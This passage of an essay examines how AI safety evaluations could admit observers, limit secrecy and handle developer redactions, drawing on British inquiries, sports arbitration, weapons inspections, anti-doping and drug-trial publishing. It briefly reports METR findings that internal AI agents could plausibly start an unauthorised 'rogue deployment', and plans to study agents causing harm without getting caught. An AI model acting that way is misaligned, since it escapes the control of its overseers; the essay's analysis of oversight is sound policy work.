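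Restrictions on access can be broad or narrow, as the earlier inquiries cited in the government's explanatory notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005* show. The Ayling and Neale inquiries, which concerned two doctors, admitted people with an interest in the case but not the general public. The Penrose inquiry into the collapse of the insurer Equitable Life admitted only the panel, the witness and, where appropriate, the witness's lawyers. The Hutton inquiry into the death of the weapons expert David Kelly was mostly public and withheld only a small amount of highly sensitive material. More than a third of the notable inquiries in the 15 years before the Act restricted access in some way.

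The minister and the chair can change their own restrictions during an inquiry, but not each other's. After the inquiry ends, the minister can only loosen or remove limits on what people may publish. AI evaluators could copy this rule. For example, if a developer keeps a fact confidential because it concerns an unreleased model, the restriction could end on the day of release.

Ministers' power to restrict access to inquiries creates a conflict of interest, because inquiries often examine the government's own conduct. The legal scholar Ireton argues that this power seriously undermines public trust in an inquiry's independence. A developer that decides who may watch its own evaluation has the same conflict of interest.

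### Mutu and Pechstein v Switzerland

Claudia Pechstein is a German speed skater with five Olympic gold medals. In 2009 the International Skating Union banned her for two years because of unusual values in her blood, although she had never tested positive for a banned drug. She appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, a private tribunal in Lausanne, and asked for a public hearing. The tribunal refused, heard two days of evidence and upheld the ban.

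After losing again in the Swiss Federal Court, Pechstein took Switzerland to the European Court of Human Rights. The court combined her case with that of Adrian Mutu, a Romanian footballer whom football's authorities had ordered to pay Chelsea about €17 million after he tested positive for cocaine. Pechstein challenged the whole arbitration system, while Mutu complained unsuccessfully about two individual arbitrators.

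In *Case of Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights first had to settle whether Pechstein, an athlete, had given up her right to an ordinary court. People can give up that right only freely, and Pechstein had to accept the sports tribunal if she wanted to compete. The tribunal therefore owed her all the guarantees of a fair trial. The court then decided separately whether the tribunal was independent and whether it should have heard her in public.

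Pechstein argued that the appointment system favoured the sports federations. She could choose one of the three arbitrators, but only from a closed list. Federations and Olympic committees had proposed three-fifths of the people on it, and a council drawn from the same bodies made the final selection. The judges accepted that these organisations had "real influence" over appointments but found no violation, by five votes to two. The list had about 300 names, and Pechstein had offered no evidence against the arbitrators in general. She had challenged only the president of her panel, and the judges found her allegations too vague. The tribunal's funding from sports bodies did not disqualify it, since governments also pay for the courts that hear cases against them.

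Judges Keller and Serghides dissented, arguing that if a tribunal's structure makes it look dependent, nobody should have to prove that each arbitrator was biased. Their view is more useful for AI evaluations, where outsiders can see who appointed a panel but can rarely get evidence about its individual members.

The court found the tribunal independent enough, but all seven judges agreed with Pechstein that her hearing should have been public. The two sides disputed the facts, many experts had testified, and the stigma of a doping ban could damage an athlete's professional reputation. None of the accepted reasons for a closed hearing applied. The court awarded her €8,000, although it saw no evidence that a public hearing would have changed the result.

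The right to a public hearing has an exception for cases that raise only legal or highly technical questions. The European Court of Human Rights applied this exception to Switzerland's Federal Court, which had also refused Pechstein a public hearing but had not re-examined the facts.

In a press release the same day, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (2018) emphasised the part of the judgment it had won, the European court's recognition of its independence. But it also changed its rules, and athletes can now have a public hearing in disciplinary and ethics cases by asking for one, according to the Council of Europe's *Switzerland* (2020). Public hearings don't replace checks on who is on the panel, though. When the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang had one in November 2019, anyone watching could tell that the interpreting from Chinese was poor, but not that the panel's president had posted tweets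 about Chinese people that cast doubt on his impartiality. Those tweets later led Switzerland's Federal Court to overturn Sun's eight-year ban.

The judgment doesn't govern AI evaluations, which do not settle anyone's legal rights, but its reasoning is a good guide to when an audience matters. An automated biology quiz is a technical exercise, and few people would learn much from watching software grade it. An investigation into whether a company broke its safety promises is much more like Pechstein's case, because the facts are disputed and a reputation is at stake.

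But the tribunal's new rule, which opens a hearing when the accused asks for it, would not work for AI. Pechstein wanted a public hearing because she was the weaker party, whereas a developer facing an embarrassing finding would usually prefer privacy. It therefore makes more sense to follow the British inquiries and require the developer to justify a closed hearing.

### Observers at weapons inspections

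A government that suspects another of hiding chemical weapons can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in that country. The inspectors work for an international body, and none may come from either of the two states. The accuser can also send an observer, under rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and its annex, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The observer's part in the inspection goes as follows:

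1. The accuser names the observer in its request. The inspected state should normally agree. It can refuse, but the final report must record the refusal.
2. The observer travels to the site, can contact the accuser's government throughout, and sees only what the inspected state allows.
3. The inspectors keep the observer informed about their work and findings. The observer can make recommendations, which the inspectors are free to reject.
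4. The inspectors write the report. They must state how much access and cooperation they received, and how far this let them do their job.

The inspected state can protect unrelated secrets through what the treaty calls managed access. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or restrict a chemical test to showing whether particular substances are present. It may also ask the inspectors to pick some of the buildings at random instead of entering them all. If it hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden item is unrelated to the suspected violation.

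These rules look well suited to rival governments checking each other's AI companies, but nobody has tried them. The OPCW, which enforces the treaty, reported in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that no state had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. Rivals agreed on paper to accept each other's observers, but there is no evidence of what an observer would see at an inspection, or whether the accuser would believe the result.

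The recorded refusal is the easiest part to copy. A developer could refuse an observer from a rival government or a victim's company, as long as the published report named that observer. Readers could then judge whether the refusal was reasonable.

### Observers in anti-doping

At a doping test, the athlete's urine goes into two bottles, the A and B samples, which are sealed before they reach the laboratory. If the A sample tests positive, the athlete can ask for a test of the B sample, and can attend its opening and analysis or send someone else. The World Anti-Doping Agency's standard (WADA, 2021) also requires the authorities to propose at least two other dates if the athlete can't come. If none of those dates works, the laboratory goes ahead with an independent witness, who checks that nobody has tampered with the bottle and that its numbers match the paperwork.

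The witness doesn't need to know any chemistry to do this. AI evaluations could have a similar witness to confirm that the company released the same model that the evaluators tested. A computer can calculate a short code from a model's file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. The witness could compare the codes from before testing and at release without seeing the model's weights. The filters and other software around the model would need their own codes, because the model's code wouldn't reveal changes to them.

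Sports arbitrators take the right to attend a test seriously. In September 2009 the Chinese judo champion Tong Wen learned that her A sample had tested positive for clenbuterol, a banned drug. She asked for her B sample to be tested, then withdrew the request on the advice of her national association. China Daily (2011) reported that the International Judo Federation tested it anyway without telling her. In *Wen Tong v. International Judo Federation (IJF)* (2011), the Court of Arbitration for Sport held that she had a right to attend the test no matter who had requested it, and overturned her ban.

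That penalty gives authorities a strong reason to invite the athlete, but it also lets someone who took a banned drug escape punishment because of a procedural mistake. The same penalty would be too risky when testing a dangerous AI model. If evaluators forgot to invite the company to a test, it would be sensible to repeat the test with the company present and keep any safeguards in place until then.

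WADA also sends teams of independent observers to watch the people who run the testing at major games. The observers give advice during the games and publish a report afterwards. In March 2026 one team observed the Winter Paralympics, where testers collected 844 samples. The team made 22 recommendations, according to the International Paralympic Committee's *IPC's Milano Cortina 2026 Anti-Doping programme described as "outstanding" by WADA* (2026). Its leader was the head of Serbia's anti-doping agency, so she knew the work from experience but did not belong to the organisation she was reviewing.

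Such advice can have lasting effects. An observers' recommendation led to special testing programmes in the months before every Olympics, starting in 2016, according to the International Testing Agency's *Milano Cortina 2026 Pre-Games Report* (2026).

Observers can also miss fraud that happens when they aren't looking. WADA's observers praised the testing at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. It later emerged that Russian officials had been passing athletes' samples through a hole in the laboratory wall at night to replace the urine with clean urine. An AI company could deceive a visiting observer more easily, by showing a good test and leaving out a bad one. Observers need some power to choose what they see and when they arrive.

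### Company staff watching the evaluators

Developers want observers too, mainly to stop embedded evaluators from taking secrets to rivals. Reuters reported in October 2026, citing one unnamed person familiar with the talks, that one measure under discussion was to have company employees observe the embedded teams as they worked. It did not report that any company had adopted the measure.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent for letting the inspected party watch. An inspected state may accompany inspectors and observe everything they do to verify compliance, as long as its escorts do not delay or hinder them. It can also have a representative present when inspectors interview staff at the site. The representative may object to a question as irrelevant. If the chief inspector insists it is relevant, the question goes to the state in writing, and the inspectors can note any refusal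 to answer in their report.

But the treaty balances these rights with obligations that AI companies don't have. The inspectors work for an organisation that the inspected state does not control, and the state must let them in. During a challenge inspection, the accusing state may also have an observer present. The proposal Reuters described would add observers only for the company, which already chooses the evaluators and grants them access.

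Staff may also be less willing to speak when their employer is listening. In January 2003, for example, the UN's chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that his team had asked 11 people in Baghdad for interviews. All of them insisted on speaking at the Iraqi government's monitoring office or with an official present. Blix suggested that they might want proof that they hadn't said anything the authorities would dislike. Staff at AI companies face nothing like the dangers of Saddam Hussein's Iraq, but an engineer who has unsold shares and a manager in the room still has reasons to be careful about what she says.

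Blix's explanation also suggests that privacy might not help much if management knows who spoke to the evaluators. A company that later found an embarrassing fact in a report could guess where it came from. Evaluators could reduce this risk by interviewing many people, including some who probably have little to tell them.

The Evaluator Forum's letter asks for private conversations with staff, which would at least keep company observers out of interviews. In the rest of the evaluation, a developer could get much of the protection an observer provides by logging every file an evaluator opens. Neither method would stop an evaluator from remembering a secret, but an observer would also learn which problem the evaluators were investigating, and the company could prepare its defence or quietly fix that one problem before they finished. If a company does use observers, they should handle only security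 and should not report to the managers whose work is under examination.

### AI evaluations so far

Commissioned AI evaluations normally take place in private, often under confidentiality agreements. By contrast, anyone can watch most of the US drug regulator's expert committees discuss a drug. Government institutes have tested models for years, but as evaluators rather than as observers of other evaluators' work.

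Civil society groups have joined discussions about how to test. In 2026 the international network of government institutes met in Seoul alongside companies and civil society organisations, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Members demonstrated evaluation tools, discussed the difficulties of testing AI agents and completed their first guide to good practice. Letting a campaign group watch the test of an unreleased model would be a much bigger step than including civil society in a meeting about methods.

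The Hugging Face investigation would have been a good first case for allowing an observer. Hugging Face was a victim with a grievance, so giving it a seat on the panel might have looked unfair to OpenAI. As an observer, it could have commented on the scope without influencing the verdict. It would also have been well placed to notice if the dates OpenAI chose left out something important.

### What needs to stay secret

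The case for closed testing is strongest while the tests are running, because leaked questions could end up in a developer's training data. Evaluators can avoid such leaks by showing observers retired questions or a few examples. But they may still need the current questions for the next model, which could be only weeks away.

Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much openness as possible about the purpose and methods of an evaluation, but it would withhold test data on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats, as well as findings about how to get past a model's safeguards. Keeping such dangerous information from the public seems right, but it does not justify excluding every observer. An expert who already works with such material could watch under the same security rules as the evaluators.

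Trade secrets are more difficult because the developer knows best what is sensitive and also gains most from exaggerating how sensitive it is. Under the managed-access rule, a developer that wants to hide part of a system should have to show in some other way that the hidden part does not affect the finding.

An observer can be useful without seeing everything. Suppose an evaluator has graded 1,000 of a model's answers and misgraded 5% of them. An outside observer who checked 60 of the grades at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. For this to work, the observer must pick the 60, not the company or the evaluator.

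Evaluators also need privacy to argue among themselves, because they might hesitate to raise a half-formed doubt or admit they had changed their minds if the public could watch. Even the judges who ruled that Pechstein should have had a public hearing deliberated in private.

### Which stages could be open

These concerns apply to some stages of an evaluation much more than others, so a developer has no good reason to close all of it. One possible division is this:

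| Stage | Who could watch | What would stay closed |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the scope | The public, with comments from affected groups | Details of an unreleased model |
| Choosing the methods | The public and outside experts | The actual test questions |
| Running the tests | A few outside experts with security clearance; company staff for security only | Nearly everything, until the report |
| Interviewing staff | Nobody from the company's management | Names and identifying details |
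| Reaching a judgement | Nobody | The discussion and early drafts |
| Presenting the results | The public, affected groups and the company | Dangerous details and proven trade secrets |

Most of these measures would add little delay. Publishing the scope takes a few minutes once it is written, although collecting comments takes longer. A public hearing takes much longer to arrange, and developers now release models so often that holding one for each would be impractical. Hearings would be most useful after a serious incident or when a company disputes an accusation that it broke its promises. For routine tests, publishing the scope and methods and having an outside witness would probably be enough.

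Someone also has to rule on requests for secrecy, and AI has no equivalent of an inquiry chair. Until a law creates that role, a developer and its evaluators could agree in advance on a retired judge with security clearance to make these rulings. After the report on the July attack came out, such a judge could have held a public hearing where OpenAI, the investigators and Hugging Face answered questions. The judge could have withheld any technical details that would help someone repeat the attack.

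## Who decides what the report may say in public?

Few people will watch an evaluation, so most will know it only through the published report. The developer may also have some control over that report, from removing a few facts to blocking its publication.

### Forms of editorial control

People use "editorial control" for at least five different powers:

| Power | What the developer can do | What readers may lose |
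|---|---|---|
| Veto | Stop the report from appearing | Everything, often including the fact that an evaluation took place |
| Approval of the text | Hold the report back until it accepts the wording | Criticism that the evaluator softened to get approval |
| Redaction in fixed categories | Remove certain kinds of fact, such as trade secrets | Those facts, and sometimes any means of checking the conclusion |
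| Delay | Postpone publication | The chance to act while the findings still matter |
| Withdrawal | Leave partway through and take its information with it | The company's results, and perhaps the knowledge that it took part |

A developer with the right to approve the text can veto the report by refusing approval. A right to redact gives it less control, but only if the categories of information it may remove are narrow. If the contract defines everything the evaluator learns as confidential, a developer that may remove confidential information can remove nearly the whole report. Delay does the least harm when it has a fixed end and a purpose. The US audit regulator, for example, gives audit firms a year to fix some faults before publishing them.

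METR has worked under several of these arrangements. OpenAI reviewed METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 before publication. When a reader on the forum LessWrong asked what had been removed, Lucas Sato of METR listed three things: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said the cuts had not affected the report's conclusions or tone, and that the review was reasonable for a report that was never meant as formal oversight.

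### Four developers and a silent exit

METR got better terms for its next large project. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models, read their unedited reasoning and see a wide range of private information. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which of their secrets it could disclose, METR wrote a public report, published in May.

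The main conclusion of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made one that was hard to shut down.

None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response. But each company could redact or anonymise any private information about itself. METR promised to flag a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admitted that this judgement was subjective. Some interesting supporting details were redacted without being flagged.

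Each company could also leave without explanation at any time before it approved the use of its private information. This could badly distort an industry-wide report. Suppose ten developers join and three have a serious problem. If two of those three leave silently, readers see eight developers, one of which has the problem. The problem rate appears to be 12.5% instead of 30%, although every sentence in the report is true. Readers also can't tell whether a missing company refused, left or never got an invitation.

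METR said that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected both its offer of a silent exit and its "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its main assessment.

That last admission is less damaging than it might sound, because a careful editor would cut a weak and irrelevant claim anyway. It is unclear, though, whether METR would have cut a flattering claim as readily. The high bar for contesting redactions is more worrying, because readers can't see what was redacted and rely on METR to object. METR stood by its conclusions but said future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure.

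### The October negotiations

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But in mid-October, Reuters reported that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication in private talks on 5 October, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

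Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

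Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and OpenAI's answer did not rule out control over part of a report. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies often use such clauses, but the clauses are a bigger problem in safety evaluations because, as another person told Reuters, the information a developer most wants to protect can also show how risky a model is.

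The Hugging Face investigation had already shown that a company can affect a report without redacting it. OpenAI removed private information, but the investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing the company's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. Readers can't see a change of emphasis the way they can see a blacked-out passage. The developer should still be able to point out mistakes, so one solution is to publish its comments with a list of the changes that followed.

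On 14 October, METR published its own approach to working with AI companies on assessments the public might rely on. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to let evaluators be open about redactions and limits on access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* accompanies this with proposals for three investigations:

- One would study a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training might be hiding evidence of worse behaviour.
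- Another would examine whether its internal agents could do serious harm without getting caught.
- The third would measure how much AI automation was speeding up the growth of its models' abilities.

METR would work with the developer to produce evidence on each question and share it with the public. This gives readers something to compare the eventual report with. If a developer agreed to release its incident figures and later removed them, readers could see that it had reversed its decision.

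The next day, Anthropic announced its terms for METR's embedded team. The company can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices, but it can require "narrowly defined redactions", according to Reuters. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need the company's approval to publish, so their reports should state this prominently.

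### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's November study tested what a developer does when much of the best evidence is sensitive. The study began in August, before Anthropic agreed to these terms, and gave Anthropic a broader right to redact, covering any private information in the report. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

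The team wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of the change was due to AI. It concluded that, on well-specified tasks, the models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. By this measure, the company's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are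 less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build models, did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average. That estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, and is far larger than the doubling in the models' rate of improvement, so staff may have exaggerated, or AI may speed up only part of the work.

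METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would hold back progress over the following 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, so it could not be sure it had found them all. AI was not yet making the most important contributions to training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could change.

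### What Anthropic removed

According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from METR's full report of about 100 pages, including the detailed description of the data METR could see and the analysis of bottlenecks. The redactions also kept METR from giving its more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German copy of the report, includes a statement of what METR could say about the redactions. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its power to redact, and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing information. It used these rights fully, with a table showing which key evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without giving away the secret.

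On the bottleneck question, for example, readers know that METR found no serious bottleneck, that it changed its mind during the study and that it might be wrong again. They aren't told why it changed its mind, so an outside specialist can't tell whether METR overlooked something. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of runaway AI progress who complained that the report "is missing too much". By contrast, thezvi thinks METR is hinting that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, though METR considered much of the hidden evidence ambiguous.

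Anthropic's control over the evidence did not stop METR from criticising the company. METR also reviewed the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It concluded, and was able to say, that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

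Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions on the day the study came out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, accepting that this made METR's work harder to check. But he thought that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give other developers a "roadmap" and worsen the risks that worried METR. He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive. He believed Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons, and promised that it would soon publish its own analysis.

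That analysis could add useful facts, but it can't replace the missing evidence, because Anthropic will again choose what to include.

### Cotra's case for open evidence

Six weeks before METR's study came out, Cotra (2026), a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a conclusion without evidence isn't enough. An auditor needs a precise claim to check, Cotra wrote, and developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague for that. Cotra therefore argued that evaluators should work more like scientists than auditors: they should think of possible explanations, find ways to test them and publish as much of the resulting evidence as they can.

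Readers would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying. But they would not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions, because they could examine the evidence and reach their own view. Cotra expects three benefits:

1. Developers could learn from each other's safety work. They find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private, so they rely mostly on what others publish, which is rarely detailed enough to copy.
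2. Scientists outside the companies could help to set safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but have much less to gain than company employees from faster development.
3. Outsiders could judge the evaluators. A developer would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one if every evaluator had to explain its evidence and methods.

She accepts that no evaluator will fully meet this standard. The Hugging Face report described its methods but did not include the investigators' prompts or code. The November study fell much further short, and METR acknowledged in the report that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

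### Would the evidence help rivals?

McCandlish's objection is strongest against the first of these benefits, because competitors can use what a developer publishes to build models faster as well as to make them safer. Cotra's argument therefore works best for evidence about incidents, monitoring and failed safeguards, since everyone benefits when competitors learn from it. It is weakest for the subject of the November study, because competitors would most like to copy methods that speed up research.

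But some evidence about speed reveals little about how to achieve it. For example, Anthropic let METR publish a chart showing that scores have risen twice as fast. A description of a training method that saves half the computing power would reveal a great deal. Most of the argument is about information between these extremes, such as how much computing power a company spends on experiments or which teams benefit most from AI. A rival couldn't copy anything directly from these facts, but it could use them to decide where to invest.

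The size of the harm also depends on how much rivals already know. If three competitors have found the same method independently, hiding it mostly keeps it from outside scientists. Anthropic may not know whether they have, and METR could hardly tell Anthropic if it had learned this from its work elsewhere. The harm also shrinks as a method ages. Methods go out of date sooner when progress is faster, so the acceleration that makes the evidence sensitive also strengthens the case for releasing it after a fixed period.

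Another option is to show the evidence to more people without publishing it. A few scientists who don't work for an AI developer could read the full 100 pages on Anthropic's premises and say publicly whether they agree with METR. thezvi wants Congress to see the report, by subpoena if necessary. Either option would provide a check on METR's judgement without giving competitors a roadmap, though most readers would still have to trust the people who had seen the evidence.

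The objection would also be much weaker if developers weren't racing each other. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a plan by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly and let each other see all of the research. If either side disliked what it saw, the two could agree to ban it. Under such a deal, they could discuss a faster method and perhaps ban it. No such deal exists, so Anthropic's concern is reasonable for now, but it doesn't justify every redaction the company made in November.

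### Who controls the results of drug trials

Medicine has dealt for decades with companies that pay for research and influence what gets published. In 1990, Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, finished a study that found cheaper thyroid drugs equivalent to Synthroid, the leading brand. Synthroid's maker had paid for the study under a contract that required the company's written consent to publish. Under threat of legal action, Dong withdrew the paper in January 1995, after it had been accepted, and it did not appear until 1997.

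To find out how common such terms were, Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2006) compared the protocols (detailed plans) of 44 industry-initiated trials with the published articles. Ethics committees in Copenhagen had approved the trials in 1994 and 1995. In 40 of the protocols (91%), the sponsor restricted the investigators' right to publish in some way. In 22, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the articles mentioned these restrictions.

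Sponsors could also see results as they accumulated in 16 trials, and in another 16 they could stop the trial at any time for any reason. Gøtzsche's team found similar publication restrictions in 44 protocols from 2004. The samples were small and came from one city. The researchers counted the rights that trial documents gave sponsors, so the study doesn't show how often sponsors used them.

The published record can mislead readers when unwelcome results are left out. Erick Turner and colleagues (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008) traced 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA. The agency considered 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were presented as positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%. Contracts may not have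 caused this, because researchers and journals can also lose interest in disappointing results.

Medical journals tried to fix both problems. In 2001 the editors of leading journals said they would not publish studies whose sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. In 2004 they said they would consider new trials only if the researchers had registered them publicly before enrolling the first patient, so that even unpublished trials would leave a public record. A 2007 US law went further and required results from many trials to be posted on a public register, usually within a year of completion.

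Nicholas DeVito and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2020) found that 41% of the trials due to report under that law had done so on time, and 64% had reported at all. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not imposed any by then.

Registration would be an easy way to make withdrawals visible. METR could list the participating companies and its main questions publicly before it started, and record any departure. Developers might be less willing to join, which is presumably why METR let them withdraw quietly. But four of the largest have already taken part, so refusing a second round would itself attract attention. AI has no equivalent of the journals' power to enforce registration, because an evaluator can publish on its own website. The closest substitute would be for governments and large customers to ignore unregistered evaluations.

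The comparison with medicine is less helpful for trade secrets. A patent still protects a drug after its maker publishes the formula and trial results. AI developers often rely on secrecy instead, so they can permanently lose an advantage through publication. Evaluators can therefore adopt medicine's rule against hiding a whole study more easily than its growing expectation that researchers will share the data.

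### Settling a disputed redaction

When an evaluator thinks a redaction goes too far, the simplest arrangement is to let the company decide whether it stays. The company knows which facts are sensitive, it can answer quickly, and the evaluator cannot publish a secret by mistake. But the company is then judging a dispute in which it has a stake. Its staff may sincerely, and sometimes correctly, believe that an embarrassing fact is also a commercial secret.

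Under another approach, the company decides what to redact, but the evaluator can tell readers how much the redactions matter. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed five redactions individually. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property, but METR noted that one of these protected commercially sensitive information instead. Anthropic had made the fifth for public safety, and METR suggested adding operational security as a reason. METR thought that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

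This works well when little is missing. METR could see the hidden passages, so readers had more than the company's word that the passages were unimportant. With a redaction as large as November's, the evaluator can only warn readers that they are missing a lot. The warning led to some bad publicity for Anthropic and a public explanation from McCandlish, but it gave outside scientists nothing new to examine. Such a warning also requires an evaluator willing to complain, and only months earlier METR had set itself a high bar for complaining.

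A neutral third party could order the company to release a passage, much as the chair of a British inquiry decides on restriction orders. Similarly, when someone challenges a government agency in an American court for refusing to release documents, the agency normally has to list and justify each item it withholds, and a judge can read the documents in private. METR's table of missing evidence resembles such a list, but nobody had the power to act on it.

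For AI, the arbiter would have to weigh how much a passage would help a competent rival against how much it would help a reader judge the risk. The arbiter would usually keep training methods secret but let the report disclose that a safeguard had failed, unless the details would help someone exploit the failure. For the many cases in between, the arbiter could order a summary, a range instead of an exact number, or a later release date.

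Finding an arbiter would be difficult. A retired judge would need technical advisers who worked for none of the developers, and letting a developer choose and pay the arbiter would bring back the problem the arbiter was meant to solve. A company can't take back a fact once it is public, so it would make sense to keep a disputed passage secret until the arbiter rules. A deadline of perhaps two weeks would ensure that the company gained little by dragging out the argument. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered an arbiter in the terms Reuters reported in October.

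Most redactions wouldn't need an arbiter. An evaluator could accept or comment on the minor ones, as METR did in March, and call in the arbiter only when a redaction would prevent readers from checking a main conclusion. The November study would have met that condition. An arbiter might still have agreed with Anthropic about redacting the training methods, but could have asked why the whole analysis of bottlenecks had to be redacted too.

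## Should the developer see and answer criticism before it is published?

Removing trade secrets from a report does not make it accurate. A right of response makes mistakes less likely, because company staff know their own systems and will notice if an evaluator tested the wrong version of a filter. It also protects the company's reputation. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when METR's November study came out, and a false accusation then could do a lot of damage before anyone corrected it. The evaluator benefits too, because one obvious mistake gives a company an excuse to dismiss the rest of the report.

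### Facts, judgements and verdicts

Suppose an evaluator writes in a draft report that a developer's filter blocked 60 of 100 dangerous requests, and calls this inadequate. The developer replies that 20 of the 40 requests that got through had gone to a test server with no filter. If this is true, the filter blocked 60 of 80 requests, or 75%, and the evaluator has to correct the figure.

The developer might then argue that 75% is good enough because its staff also review suspicious accounts. This is a dispute about judgement, so the evaluator should consider the argument but need not accept it, and readers who see both sides can decide for themselves. But if the developer asks the evaluator to change "inadequate" to "improving", and brings up access to its next model in the same phone call, it is negotiating the verdict. The evaluator should refuse and tell readers about the request.

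In practice, corrections are hard to separate from disagreements, because a company can present a disagreement as a correction by complaining that the report "fails to mention" something favourable. For instance, the Hugging Face report was changed after OpenAI commented on it, and readers can't tell which changes fixed mistakes.

Even honest corrections can bias a report in the developer's favour. Suppose a draft contains 10 mistakes that make the developer look worse than it is and 10 that make it look better. The developer gets eight of the unfavourable mistakes corrected but has little reason to mention the favourable ones. The published report then has 12 mistakes instead of 20, but 10 of the 12 favour the developer. An evaluator could reduce this bias by also showing the draft to someone with the opposite interest, such as the victim of an incident.

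### Salmon's six principles

British inquiries have been dealing with these problems for decades. In 1963 Lord Denning, a senior judge, investigated the Profumo affair, a scandal that had forced the war minister to resign. He questioned witnesses in private, so the people he criticised had not heard what others said about them. A Royal Commission under another judge, Cyril Salmon (later Lord Salmon), proposed six principles in 1966 to make inquiries fairer:

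1. Before an inquiry involves anyone, it must be satisfied that there are circumstances affecting that person that it intends to investigate.
2. People learn of the allegations against them, and the substance of the evidence, before they testify.
3. They get enough time to prepare and the help of lawyers, normally at public expense.
4. Their own lawyers can question them, and they can state their case in public.
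5. The inquiry hears any relevant witness they want to call, if this is reasonably practicable.
6. Their lawyers can cross-examine witnesses whose evidence may affect them.

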